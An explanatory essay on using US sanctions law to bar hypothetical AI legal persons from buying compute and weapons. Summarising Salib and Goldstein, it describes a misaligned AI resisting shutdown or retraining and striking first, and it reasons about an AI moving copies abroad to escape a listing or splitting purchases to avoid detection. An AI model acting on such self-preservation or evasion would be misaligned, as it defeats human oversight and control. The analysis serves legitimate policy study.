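# Economic sanctions as a model for keeping AI persons out of the markets for computing power and weapons

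## Why would anyone want to bar an AI from buying certain things?

An AI person would be an AI system that could legally own property, make contracts and sue. None exists today, but some legal scholars want the law to create them because they think an AI with something to lose would have a reason to keep the peace. The same scholars worry about how such an AI might spend its money. It could buy weapons, or it could buy compute (the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run AI systems) and use it to make itself more capable. Governments already use economic sanctions to keep particular buyers out of markets, and US sanctions are especially far-reaching. Whether sanctions could keep AI persons from buying compute and weapons is an open question.

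### What it means to be a person in law

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Every human is one, and companies are too because legal systems allow it. A haulage firm with two owners, for example, can own lorries, lease a depot, sue a customer who fails to pay, and be sued if one of its lorries knocks down a wall. If one of the owners dies, the firm's contracts continue. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) traces this arrangement to the Dutch East India Company, which from 1602 could own property and go to court as an entity rather than as a collection of individuals.

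*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes human persons, who would exist anyway and whom the law merely recognises, from corporate persons, which a legal act can create or dissolve. An AI could become a person on the corporate model without anyone first settling whether it is conscious.

Alexander and colleagues found that, for now, the law treats AI systems as objects, like cars or dogs, wherever it has ruled on the matter. Software already closes trades and negotiates contracts, and Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that statutes such as the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make those deals valid by attributing them to the software's user. When an AI agent orders chips today, the legal buyer is therefore a human or company. Any money the AI controls also legally belongs to someone else. The law professor Peter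 Salib, interviewed by Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagined the head of OpenAI emptying a cryptocurrency wallet that belonged, in some informal sense, to a future model called GPT-6. The law would not forbid this, because the coins would already be his.

Brakel notes that legislators in several US states have moved to keep things that way by prohibiting personhood for AI. Argentina's government wants the opposite. It sent a bill to Congress in late May 2026, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026), and in June President Javier Milei argued for "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. Such a company, run by AI agents or robots, could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*,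 reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

Beraza (2026), in *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, reported that by late August the government was negotiating changes to find the votes. It was still a bill in late September, when experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called it a leap into the void. Its fate matters outside Argentina because, according to Chesterman, if one state gave AI systems some kind of legal personality, other states would probably recognise it.

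Brakel's essay is the reply to Milei from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. It calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" and cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters wanted AI always treated as a tool under human control, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. Brakel's main legal objection is that a firm could set up an AI entity, let it take risks the firm would rather avoid, and abandon it when it fails. Chesterman shares the concern, noting that if a self-driving car were liable for its own crash but owned nothing, nobody would be compensated. He thinks most legal systems could grant AIs personhood but none has to, and that all should hold off for now.

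Two more of Brakel's objections apply directly to sanctions. An AI system can be copied thousands of times overnight, so it is unclear what a sanction against one would cover. And nobody knows whether taking money from an AI deters it the way a fine deters a person.

### The argument for giving AIs property

The argument for AI rights most concerned with danger is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), by Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. The article considers future AIs that can carry out long plans in pursuit of goals that only partly match what people want. Under present law such an AI is its developer's property. A developer who finds it somewhat misaligned has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, since a better-behaved replacement is worth more. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and people can foresee the resistance. Each side then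 does better by striking first, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because an AI that already expects to be deleted has little to lose.

Salib and Goldstein think a pact between people and AIs not to attack each other wouldn't work, because after a serious breach there might be no court left to hear the case. But a court can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI needs computing time for whatever it is trying to do, and people own all the computers and want vaccines. People can sell the AI computing time in exchange for a vaccine design, and if either side cheats, a judge can order a remedy. They can trade again the next day. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and an attack would end the trading, so in their model a long enough series of trades is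 worth more than winning a war.

For contract rights to work, an AI would also need property rights, so that people couldn't confiscate what it earned, and tort rights, which let a victim sue over wrongful harm, so that a human couldn't open negotiations by threatening to destroy it. Companies have all three kinds of rights in practically every country, so granting them to AIs would be less of a legal novelty than it sounds. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely. They also oppose a comprehensive right to privacy, because it would make it harder for people to see how strong an AI was becoming.

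All this depends on people continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would, because of comparative advantage. Even an AI that is better than humans at every task gains by spending its time on the most valuable work and paying humans to do the rest, just as a surgeon who types fast still hires a typist. They concede that this could fail, for instance if AIs ran short of energy that humans need to live. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less interfaith violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These studies are decent evidence about people, but weak evidence about relations between humans and AIs, because the two might differ enormously in ability and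 AIs can multiply overnight.

### What the money could buy

Salib and Goldstein themselves raise the obvious objection that wealth is power. An AI with a bank account could buy data and computing power and do research on making itself smarter. Or it could get stronger the way people do, by buying weapons or political influence.

Salib and Goldstein work out when granting an AI rights would leave people worse off than granting none. The AI has to start in a middle range, too strong for people to control easily but too weak to win a conflict without heavy losses. It also has to be able to turn its rights into more power, and to gain so much that it no longer fears a fight or profits from trade. People would then face a much stronger opponent than if the conflict had come early. Salib and Goldstein judge that rights are still more likely to reduce the danger than to add to it, because in their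 model conflict with a mid-range AI is practically certain without them. Someone who doubts that part of the model and thinks early conflict is unlikely should be much more worried about enriching the AI.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. These duties would forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. To make violations easier to find, AIs might also have to log what they used their compute for, disclose information to regulators and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the AI towards ungovernable power, so they would look harsh next to the immediate damage. An AI that broke the rules could lose money, or lose access to certain transactions, "like a crooked attorney who has lost his license."

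This exclusion punishes an individual AI for something it did. It does not shut a whole class of AIs out of a market in advance, and the article does not ban AIs from buying compute. A complete ban on compute would undermine the article's argument that trade keeps the peace, because its standard example is AIs supplying vaccines in exchange for compute, which is what they are supposed to want from people. The argument does not depend on AIs being able to buy weapons, so a complete ban on weapons would leave it intact. Any limit on compute that is compatible with Salib and Goldstein's argument has to look more like rationing or supervision.

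The article uses "sanctions" to mean penalties in general and does not propose sanctions of the kind the US Treasury runs. Applying the Treasury's model to AI persons is an inference from the worry the article raises, and it needs testing. The model may be useful because a duty on the AI works only if the AI obeys or somebody catches it. Sanctions also put duties on everyone around the target, including the bank and the seller, who have licences and reputations to lose. Salib told Filan that "know your customer" rules oblige banks to identify their clients, and that suspected money launderers end up on blacklists, but he was discussing how reputation works in ordinary commerce and did not suggest blacklisting AIs.

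*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), published in November, proposes a closer parallel. It would register every AI agent as a legal object tied to an identified legal person, and it urges organisations to admit only registered agents. This keeps AIs as property, so there would be no AI person to exclude. It also reverses the default under sanctions, where anyone may trade unless a rule or a listing forbids it, because the registry would shut out every agent that nobody has enrolled. This matters a great deal for software that can copy itself, since a new copy might evade a list of forbidden names, at least until someone connected it to the original, but would be shut out by a registry until someone enrolled it.

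### What sanctions are for

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade and finance that a government places on chosen countries, companies or people for reasons of foreign policy or security. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), in the US Treasury, runs most American sanctions. It officially names, or "designates", a target and adds it to the public Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Anyone subject to US law must then freeze any of the target's property they hold and stop dealing with the target, which lawyers call blocking. Export controls are separate rules, run mainly by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They restrict goods, software and technology based on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

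Governments use economic sanctions for two purposes that are easily confused. One is to change the target's behaviour, for example by offering to lift the restrictions if it releases prisoners. The other is denial, which means keeping goods or money from the target whatever it decides to do. If a sanctioned government continues its missile programme but gets its missiles three years late and with worse parts, the sanctions have partly worked as denial even though they failed to change its behaviour.

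Salib and Goldstein's penalties mostly serve the first purpose, influencing behavior, because they rely on an AI obeying in order to keep its wealth. Keeping a dangerous AI away from weapons also requires the second, denying access, because the most worrying AI is one that has already decided to disobey. The two purposes can conflict, since a target that has no way off the list has less reason to behave.

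Denial rarely succeeds or fails completely, so it helps to define success. A hypothetical case illustrates the four measures that matter. An AI person wants 10,000 advanced chips, which an ordinary buyer could get in two months at $30,000 each. The AI is barred from the open market, so it tries to buy them through intermediaries.

| Measure | Open market | Under exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity obtained | 10,000 chips | 4,000 chips |
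| Price paid | $30,000 each | $45,000 each |
| Delay | 2 months | 8 months |
| Chance of detection | no offence to detect | 5% per purchase |

The quantity an AI still obtains is the most direct measure of a sanction's effect, but how much a given quantity matters depends on the goods. An AI that gets 40% of the chips it wanted may still be too weak to threaten anyone, whereas one weapon out of ten could be enough for a catastrophe. A higher price drains the buyer's funds but does little against a rich buyer. Delay helps more when people use the time, for instance to build defences, and less if the buyer loses nothing by waiting.

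The risk of detection grows with repeated purchases. If each of twenty purchases had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the probability that at least one would be discovered is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so splitting an order into many small ones would be a risky way to hide it. In practice the chances are seldom independent, because a disguise that passes the first check is likely to pass the next, and a single discovery can expose all the earlier purchases.

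Detection is also the hardest of the four to estimate from experience, because court cases and enforcement actions cover only the purchases that were caught and don't show how many were missed.

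## What happens when a person's property is blocked?

A person blocked by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) still owns their property, but cannot use any of it within reach of US law unless OFAC permits it. *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (OFAC, 2026) traces the practice to a Treasury office that froze the assets of occupied countries from 1940, at first to stop Nazi Germany from seizing them. After the US entered the war, the office also froze enemy property.

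### From emergency to frozen account

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, according to the legal summary site PolicyRisk. The president can then freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has some interest. An executive order describes the kinds of people to block, and officials decide who fits the description.

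The government can designate sanctions targets quickly. On 1 May 2026 President Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on foreigners who operate in Cuban energy, mining, finance and a few other industries. The order did not automatically freeze the property of everyone in those industries. Six days later the State Department, which shares the job of designating targets with the Treasury, named the first ones, including the military-run conglomerate GAESA (Holland & Knight, in Chambers' *US Economic Sanctions*, 2026).

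OFAC publishes each name on the SDN List with details that help others recognise the target. The entries for individuals in OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026) include birth dates, birthplaces and national identity numbers, none of which an AI would have.

Each sanctions programme has its own regulations. The *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (eCFR, 2024), a typical set, cover human rights abusers and corrupt officials worldwide. Under them, a freeze begins when the government publishes notice of it, or on actual notice if that is sooner. "Property" means nearly anything, including money, ships, leases, patents, contracts, services and claims that may never come due. A transfer that breaks the rules is generally void, and signing a contract before the freeze does not excuse carrying it out afterwards.

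A bank that finds a target's money must put it in a separate, interest-bearing account in the United States and pay out only what OFAC authorises. The target owns the interest but can't use it either. The bank must report the freeze within 10 business days, and by the end of each September it must report again on whatever it still held on 30 June. The *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (eCFR, 1997) impose these reporting duties on every US person, including warehouses and software firms. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the country.

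### Blocking a payment and rejecting one

Some payments are illegal even though no blocked person has a stake in them. If a customer tells a US bank to send money to an unlisted person in Iran, the bank must refuse, but it has nothing to freeze. Lawyers call this rejecting the payment. The money goes back to the sender (Alston & Bird, 2019), and the bank reports the refusal to OFAC. If the customer instead tells the bank to pay somebody on the SDN List, the bank must freeze the money, and the customer can't have it back without a licence.

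In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (OFAC, 2026), the agency compares such a payment to a bouncing ball that, once moving, must be stopped by whoever it reaches. If a listed person applies for a bank account and encloses a deposit, the bank must reject the application and freeze the deposit. But if a customer only asks whether a payment would be legal, there is no payment to freeze, and the bank can just say no.

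Returning money that should have stayed frozen is a violation. In its notes on *OFAC FAQ 36*, the sanctions database TURBOFAC cites a 2007 enforcement action against Wachovia Bank for rejecting a wire transfer it should have blocked.

Each payment that a US bank froze would leave an excluded AI with less money to spend, whereas the AI could take the money from a rejected payment to another seller the next day.

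### Licences and removal from the list

OFAC can license most of the dealings it prohibits. Anyone who meets the conditions of a general licence can rely on it without applying, while a specific licence covers only the people and dealings it names. Several standing general licences in the Magnitsky regulations allow lawyers to represent a blocked person in court, doctors to treat one in an emergency, and blocked individuals to receive food and medicine for their own use. The lawyer's fee usually can't come from the frozen account, though. It has to come from outside the United States unless OFAC releases the frozen funds.

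Some licences allow trade across a whole industry. Chambers describes one that allowed trade in Iranian oil for two months from 22 June 2026, and others that let US companies return to the Venezuelan oil industry provided certain payments went into accounts controlled by the US government.

A target can petition OFAC for removal from the list. OFAC's examples of good grounds are that the behaviour that led to the listing has changed, the target has died, or the original reason for the listing no longer exists. If a bank froze someone's money because they share a name with a target, that person was never on the list and should instead apply for a licence to release the money.

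### What a violation costs

Under strict liability, OFAC can fine a US person who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that a customer was a target. The maximum civil penalty under IEEPA is $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

In September 2026 OFAC combined the procedures for these penalties in the Sanctions Penalties Regulations (part 505 of title 31 of the federal code). The compliance blog Mr. Sanctions used the AI model Claude to compare the old and new rules, and its post *Burning Question* (2026) concluded that neither the amounts nor the enforcement standards had changed. OFAC sends the accused a Pre-Penalty Notice and allows 30 days for a reply. If it still finds a violation, it can issue a Penalty Notice, which the accused can challenge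 only in a federal court.

The fine often starts well below the maximum. The starting figure depends on whether the violator voluntarily disclosed the violation and whether OFAC considers the case egregious, based on factors such as recklessness and harm. In an egregious case, it is the maximum, or half the maximum if the violator disclosed. In an ordinary case that the violator disclosed, it is half the value of the transaction, up to $188,850. For an ordinary violation involving a $5,000 transaction, the fine starts at $2,500 if the company disclosed it and $10,000 if it did not.

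According to Chambers, OFAC announced 14 penalties and settlements in 2025, including one of $216 million against a fund linked to a Russian oligarch, and five more in 2026 up to mid-August. That is a small number for an economy the size of America's. The system relies heavily on firms checking their own customers for fear of being penalized themselves.

### Who does the checking

OFAC encourages companies to screen their customers but does not require them all to adopt a single compliance programme. Companies screen mainly because they are strictly liable, which means OFAC can penalise them for a violation even if they did not know they were committing one. Typically, software compares the names of customers, suppliers, middlemen and parties in shipping documents with OFAC's lists, and staff then look into each match and decide whether to block, reject or go ahead with the transaction. Cloud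 companies and shippers have the same reasons to screen as banks do. In September 2025, OFAC penalised a freight forwarder and a digital asset platform, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard reported in *Sanctions in a Snap* (2025).

In its commentary on an OFAC guidance letter, *GEN 594137*, TURBOFAC concludes that OFAC won't accept a system that screens a payment only after crediting it to the recipient's account, even if the bank could still freeze the money before anyone spent it.

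Name matching would be a weak defence against an AI that could trade under a new name. If OFAC suspects that certain transactions involve a blocked person, it can also send banks criteria and require them to report any transaction that fits before processing it. For an AI person, the criteria might describe a pattern of purchases.

Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and their issuers can sometimes freeze them in a customer's wallet. In 2026 the issuer Tether and US law enforcement froze about $344 million in tokens tied to Iran's central bank, and OFAC then added two of the bank's wallet addresses to the SDN List. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if a US company's AI agent had paid such a wallet.

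Lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel argue that liability remains even when no human makes the payment. They expect the authorities to ask who controlled the payment, who knew or could have known about the risk, and who benefited. The company that deployed the agent would be the most likely to be held liable if it funded the wallet or set the spending limits. A wallet provider that signs transactions might also be liable, as might a stablecoin issuer that can freeze tokens. Developers of code that nobody can alter or control are probably safest. A company that knew its agent dealt with risky counterparties and deliberately skipped the checks could face criminal charges, because courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge.

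Enzer and colleagues advise companies to screen before the agent's payment settles, and to make the agent stop and call a human when something looks suspicious. They were writing in July 2026, before any enforcement action of this kind, so this is an informed prediction, but it fits how strict liability works elsewhere.

This assumes that the agent is a tool and that a company is responsible for it. If the agent were itself an AI person, it might owe the same duties as any other US person, and OFAC might have to fine software that has no money to pay.

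### A blocked AI orders $40 million of chips

Suppose the law recognised an AI person, and OFAC blocked it under rules like the Magnitsky regulations. The AI orders $40 million of chips from a US seller. It sends a $10 million deposit from a foreign account and tells its US bank to pay the other $30 million. A freight company is due to deliver the chips to a US data centre.

The AI's own bank has already frozen the $30 million and can't carry out the instruction. The deposit is harder to block. The US bank that receives it from abroad has to notice the AI's interest in it, freeze it and report it. If that bank misses the AI's interest and credits the seller, the seller has to freeze the money.

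The seller may not negotiate with the AI, sign a contract with it or ship it anything. If the seller signed before the freeze, it has to stop carrying out the contract. It may not keep the deposit to cover its own losses, because the rules forbid setting off a debt against blocked property.

**The shipper.** If the chips are already in transit when the freeze begins, the freight company can't deliver them. It probably can't return them to the seller either, because the contract gives the AI at least a contingent interest in them. So the chips sit in a warehouse. The owners or operators of blocked goods are responsible for the cost of upkeep but can't pay it from blocked funds, so the warehouse may not be paid for a long time. OFAC can also have the chips sold and the proceeds put in a blocked account.

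The data centre may not install the chips or run them for the AI, and it must freeze any refundable deposit the AI has left with it.

Each firm that holds some of the AI's property has to file its own report, unless it actually knows that somebody else has reported the same property.

A seller that shipped the chips anyway could face a civil penalty of up to $80 million. But if OFAC judged the sale an ordinary mistake and the seller had disclosed it, the starting figure for the penalty would be at most $188,850, less than half a percent of the order. That wouldn't deter a seller with a healthy profit margin, so deterrence depends on sellers believing that OFAC would treat carelessness about AI buyers as egregious.

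### Why full blocking would switch an AI off

The example leaves out that somebody has to be running the AI before it can order anything. Blocking forbids services as well as goods, and under the Magnitsky regulations US persons may not perform services for a blocked person's benefit anywhere in the world. The regulations give accounting, transport and public relations as examples. OFAC enforces bans on services even where nobody ships any goods. According to Chambers, OFAC announced an action in February 2026 against an individual for allegedly providing managerial services to Syria as an officer and board member of four property companies there.

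Running an AI on a server is also a service, so once OFAC blocked an AI person, any US company hosting it would have to stop. Unlike a blocked human, who can still eat, sleep and think, an AI needs a data centre to think. Full blocking would therefore switch the AI off, at least in the United States and at US companies' sites abroad, unless a licence allowed hosting.

The standing licences wouldn't help an AI person, because nobody wrote them for a person who needs electricity and processor time to survive. The food licence covers things like crops and livestock, and the medical licences cover drugs, devices and emergency treatment.

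If an AI legally owned its weights, they would presumably be blocked property. The data centre would have to keep them without running them or handing them over, so the AI would be switched off but not deleted. No regulation addresses this, so it is an inference from the general rule. A switched-off AI couldn't petition for removal from the sanctions list, instruct a lawyer or show that its behaviour had changed, so the freeze might never end unless someone acted on its behalf.

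A copy in a foreign data centre with no US connection could keep running after a listing, so an AI that feared being listed would have a good reason to move abroad early. A listing is also close to the worst possible penalty for Salib and Goldstein's purposes, since in their model the AI fights because it expects people to switch it off.

OFAC has dealt with a milder version of this problem. After it blocked the Russian oil company Lukoil in October 2025, it issued a licence allowing certain Lukoil petrol stations to keep running to spare ordinary drivers, as it explains in the September 2026 update of its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The licence has an expiry date, and OFAC has replaced it several times. *Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation; Issuance of New and Amended General Licenses* (OFAC, 15 October 2026) includes a new version for stations outside Russia.

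A hosting licence could work in a similar way. It might let named data centres run the AI up to a fixed amount of compute, require them to submit usage logs, and expire unless OFAC renewed it. A licence unlocks a blocked account only if its terms expressly allow that, so it would also have to authorise payment for the hosting. Otherwise the data centre could not be paid from the AI's blocked funds. As in the Venezuelan licences, the AI's customers could be required to pay into an account that the government controls, which would let it supervise the AI's income.

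Even with permission, a blocked AI person might not find a willing host. Chambers expected many companies to stay out of the Iranian oil trade despite the licence, partly because other US laws still made it risky. A data centre might likewise decide that one blocked customer wasn't worth the legal fees.

### Narrower bans

The worry about AI persons mostly concerns a few kinds of goods, such as computing power and weapons, and the US government has tools that are much less restrictive than freezing all of a person's property.

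Sectoral sanctions restrict particular dealings with part of an economy. In 2014 the US barred new long-term lending to certain Russian banks and energy companies, and the supply of goods and services for some of the energy companies' Arctic, deepwater and shale oil projects. These measures did not freeze the companies' property, and most other trade with them stayed legal. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a later ban on "new investment" in Russia still allowed sales of goods and services on ordinary commercial terms and the maintenance of existing investments. A compute ban with the same structure would let an AI keep the hardware it already ran on but not add to it.

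The Entity List, which BIS runs as part of export controls, is narrower still. It names foreign companies, organisations and people to whom exporters may not send specified goods or technology without a licence. It doesn't freeze their bank accounts, and because it governs exports, it would generally not cover an AI in a Virginia data centre buying chips from a seller in Texas.

The government could also block all of an AI's property and then issue a general licence for all transactions except those in named goods, such as weapons and compute above a cap. Day to day, this would work much like a ban on those goods alone, but the two would differ when something goes wrong.

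| Design | Hosting by a US company | The AI's ordinary trade | $40 million sent for forbidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | Forbidden | Forbidden | Frozen |
| Full blocking with a hosting licence | Allowed on the licence's terms | Forbidden unless licensed | Frozen |
| Full blocking with a general licence for all but named goods | Allowed | Allowed | Frozen |
| Sectoral-style ban on named goods | Allowed | Allowed | Returned |
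| Entity List | Allowed unless another export rule forbids it | Allowed, except for controlled exports | Returned |

Freezing the money makes a failed purchase expensive, which a simple ban on goods doesn't do. If a new kind of laboratory equipment turned out to be risky, OFAC could also remove it from the licence without waiting for a new executive order. It could exclude a single misbehaving AI in the same way. The drawback is that the AI's bank account and hosting would both depend on a permission that officials could withdraw at any time. An AI that doubted the officials' good faith would be back in the position that Salib and Goldstein want to avoid.

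A simple ban on named goods looks legally sufficient for weapons. A rule on compute has to set a limit, because the AI needs some compute to run, and somebody has to measure its use across every data centre that hosts it. OFAC can also block specific property without blocking everything a person owns, as it explained in 2024 in *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property*. Such an order could freeze one cluster of chips or one wallet and leave the AI running elsewhere.

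## Could an AI, or a whole class of AIs, be put on a sanctions list?

The US government could probably put a foreign AI person on the SDN List under present law if a foreign country had made it a legal person. Congress would probably have to pass a new statute before the government could list an AI person created under American law. In both cases, officials would also have to know which running program the listed name refers to, which may be the bigger problem.

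### A statute for foreign threats

IEEPA requires both a largely foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. A company formed under Argentina's bill and run by an AI would be foreign, like any other Argentine company. But if Congress let AIs register as persons in the United States, IEEPA wouldn't apply to one that ran in Virginia, served American customers and was saving money to buy chips, because neither the threat nor the property would be foreign.

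Some AIs would have ties to several countries. The terrorism sanctions rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information or informational materials* (2012), treat an entity as foreign unless it is organised solely under US law or exists solely in the United States. An AI registered and running in both Virginia and Buenos Aires would therefore count as foreign.

Courts have also read the word "interest" broadly. In a case about the Holy Land Foundation, an American charity, a federal appeals court found that Hamas had an interest in the charity's property because the charity raised money for it. The government could use the same reasoning to freeze the assets of an American AI person that worked for a sanctioned foreign group. But another appeals court refused to find that Iraq had an interest in money an American company had received under a letter of credit. The government argued that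 the company had broken its contract with Iraq, but Iraq had never made that claim. If an American AI merely owed a Canadian data centre for last month's electricity, treating all the AI's property as foreign would be hard to justify.

A runaway AI that no country recognises as a person has no nationality and legally owns nothing. There would be no AI person to list, but IEEPA could still apply to any foreign people or companies that held money for it.

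Congress could fill these gaps by defining targets by their conduct. The North Korea Sanctions and Policy Enhancement Act already does roughly this, letting the president designate "any person" who knowingly engages in certain conduct. A statute on AI persons could list conduct such as buying weapons or exceeding a compute limit, and apply wherever the AI was registered.

### What the tariff ruling left standing

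In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the president's power under IEEPA to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. The Court therefore struck down tariffs on goods from nearly every country.

The ruling does not weaken blocking. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) contrasted tariffs with the powers that IEEPA grants, which he described as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce." His examples were an order blocking diamond imports from rebels in Sierra Leone and one prohibiting transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Blocking a foreign AI person would be much like these. The Court expressly declined to set the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

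Part of the opinion could make a more ambitious use of the statute harder to defend. Roberts and two other justices relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. They saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs, and they counted it against the tariffs that no president had used IEEPA to impose them in half a century. No president has used it to exclude a new kind of legal person from American markets either. The other three justices in the majority reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text, so the doctrine did not command a majority. Even so, a president who tried to apply IEEPA to American AI persons would probably lose.

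### Is an AI a "person" under the rules?

Sanctions regulations have their own definitions of a person. The Iran rules define a person as "an individual or entity", and an entity as a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup or other organisation (*31 C.F.R. § 560.305*). The wording varies between programmes, and the definition in *31 C.F.R. § 585.303* adds governments and international organisations.

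An AI is not obviously an individual or an entity, since "individual" ordinarily means a human being and a single AI is not a group or an organisation. If it held its rights through a company, however, the company would be an entity, which OFAC can already list. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes giving AIs legal capacity in this way, through operating companies that sit inside holding companies under human control. It also reports a dispute about whether such an arrangement needs humans. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that an autonomous system could in theory set up a US limited liability company, because the rules for forming one do not explicitly require a human. Lynn LoPucki replied that such companies would help people escape responsibility and commit crimes, and wanted the law changed to prevent their formation.

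Listing a company would not necessarily stop the AI behind it, which might continue to operate through another company. Adding "AI person" to the definition would be tidier. IEEPA lets the president issue regulations that define terms, so this might not need Congress, but a definition can't extend the statute to property with no foreign interest. OFAC also has less room to interpret the statute than it used to, as its listing of a piece of software showed.

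### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain. Anyone can see payments between wallets, so someone who learns who owns a wallet can look up its other payments. Tornado Cash hides the connection between wallets using smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when a user sends them something. A user might deposit 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, into a pool, receive a password, and later use it to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. If thousands of people use the same pool, it is hard to match withdrawals to deposits.

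The developers uploaded the first contracts in 2019 and could initially change them. In 2020 they gave up that control over at least twenty contracts, including the pools, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove the code.

Some people had good reasons for using Tornado Cash to keep their transactions private. One user donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would target him if they traced the gift. Thieves used it too. On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on the SDN List, claiming that it had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen, according to WorldECR (2025). The listing covered a website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. In November OFAC replaced this listing with a broader one that also relied on the North Korea sanctions.

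Six users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash was not a person, that its unchangeable contracts were not property, and that Tornado Cash had no interest in them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas rejected all three arguments in *Van Loon v. Department of Treasury* (2023). It found that the founders, the developers and the holders of a voting token were an association because they had combined for a common purpose, even though many token holders never voted. It treated the contracts as property, comparing a smart contract to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts money in. It also found that Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they brought in fees. The judge deferred heavily to OFAC's own definitions.

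While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court told judges in another case to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, then reversed the decision on 26 November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) reasoned that property means something a person can own, and that an owner must have some control over it and be able to exclude others. Nobody could control the unchangeable contracts or keep others from using them, so even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite OFAC's sanctions.

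OFAC pointed out that its definition of property includes contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and these had only code on the other side. The owner of a vending machine can restock it or unplug it, but nobody could unplug the pools. They weren't services either, since a service involves human effort and the code was just a tool for providing one. The panel did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity or had an interest in the contracts. It said that closing the gap was up to Congress.

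OFAC took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025. The Treasury cited the "novel legal and policy issues" of using sanctions in a changing technological environment (Steptoe, *Weekly Sanctions Update*, 2025). The users also wanted a ruling, so that the government couldn't list it again. In late April, the Texas judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions (Keely, *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2025).

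The listing had lasted more than two and a half years. The tariffs also stayed in force after lower courts first ruled against them, because those courts paused their rulings until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An AI person that OFAC listed unlawfully might therefore lose years of trade even if it won its case.

### What the case means for software that owns things

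Tornado Cash's defenders won by showing that nobody owned the software. An AI person, however, would be software that can itself own property. *Van Loon* would not protect its bank balance, chips or claims against customers, because a person can own all of these. Willett's objection that there was nobody to contract with would also not apply, because others can by definition contract with an AI person.

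The decision might protect the AI's weights. If the law stopped treating an AI as anyone's property, it might not treat the weights as property either, even as property of the AI itself. Willett remarked that a client may own the right to a lawyer's services but does not own the lawyer. On that view, a data centre would have no duty to freeze the weights, though the ban on services would still prohibit it from running them. Nobody has litigated this, and a statute that created AI persons could settle it.

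The ruling is also narrower than it sounds. The law firm BCLP observes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many decentralised networks keep some control over their services, and that the court's reasoning would seem not to apply to them. Another firm, Paul Hastings, notes in *A Whirlwind of Change* that the decision did not affect OFAC's listings of other mixers or of one of Tornado Cash's founders.

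An AI would also be physically easier to stop than the pools were, because a powerful AI needs expensive hardware in data centers whose owners can switch the machines off. The pools were smart contracts, which need very little computing power and run on many machines at once.

### Could model weights count as information?

IEEPA does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials". Congress gave examples such as publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds, but did not limit the exemption to them. It is unsettled whether the exemption covers model weights.

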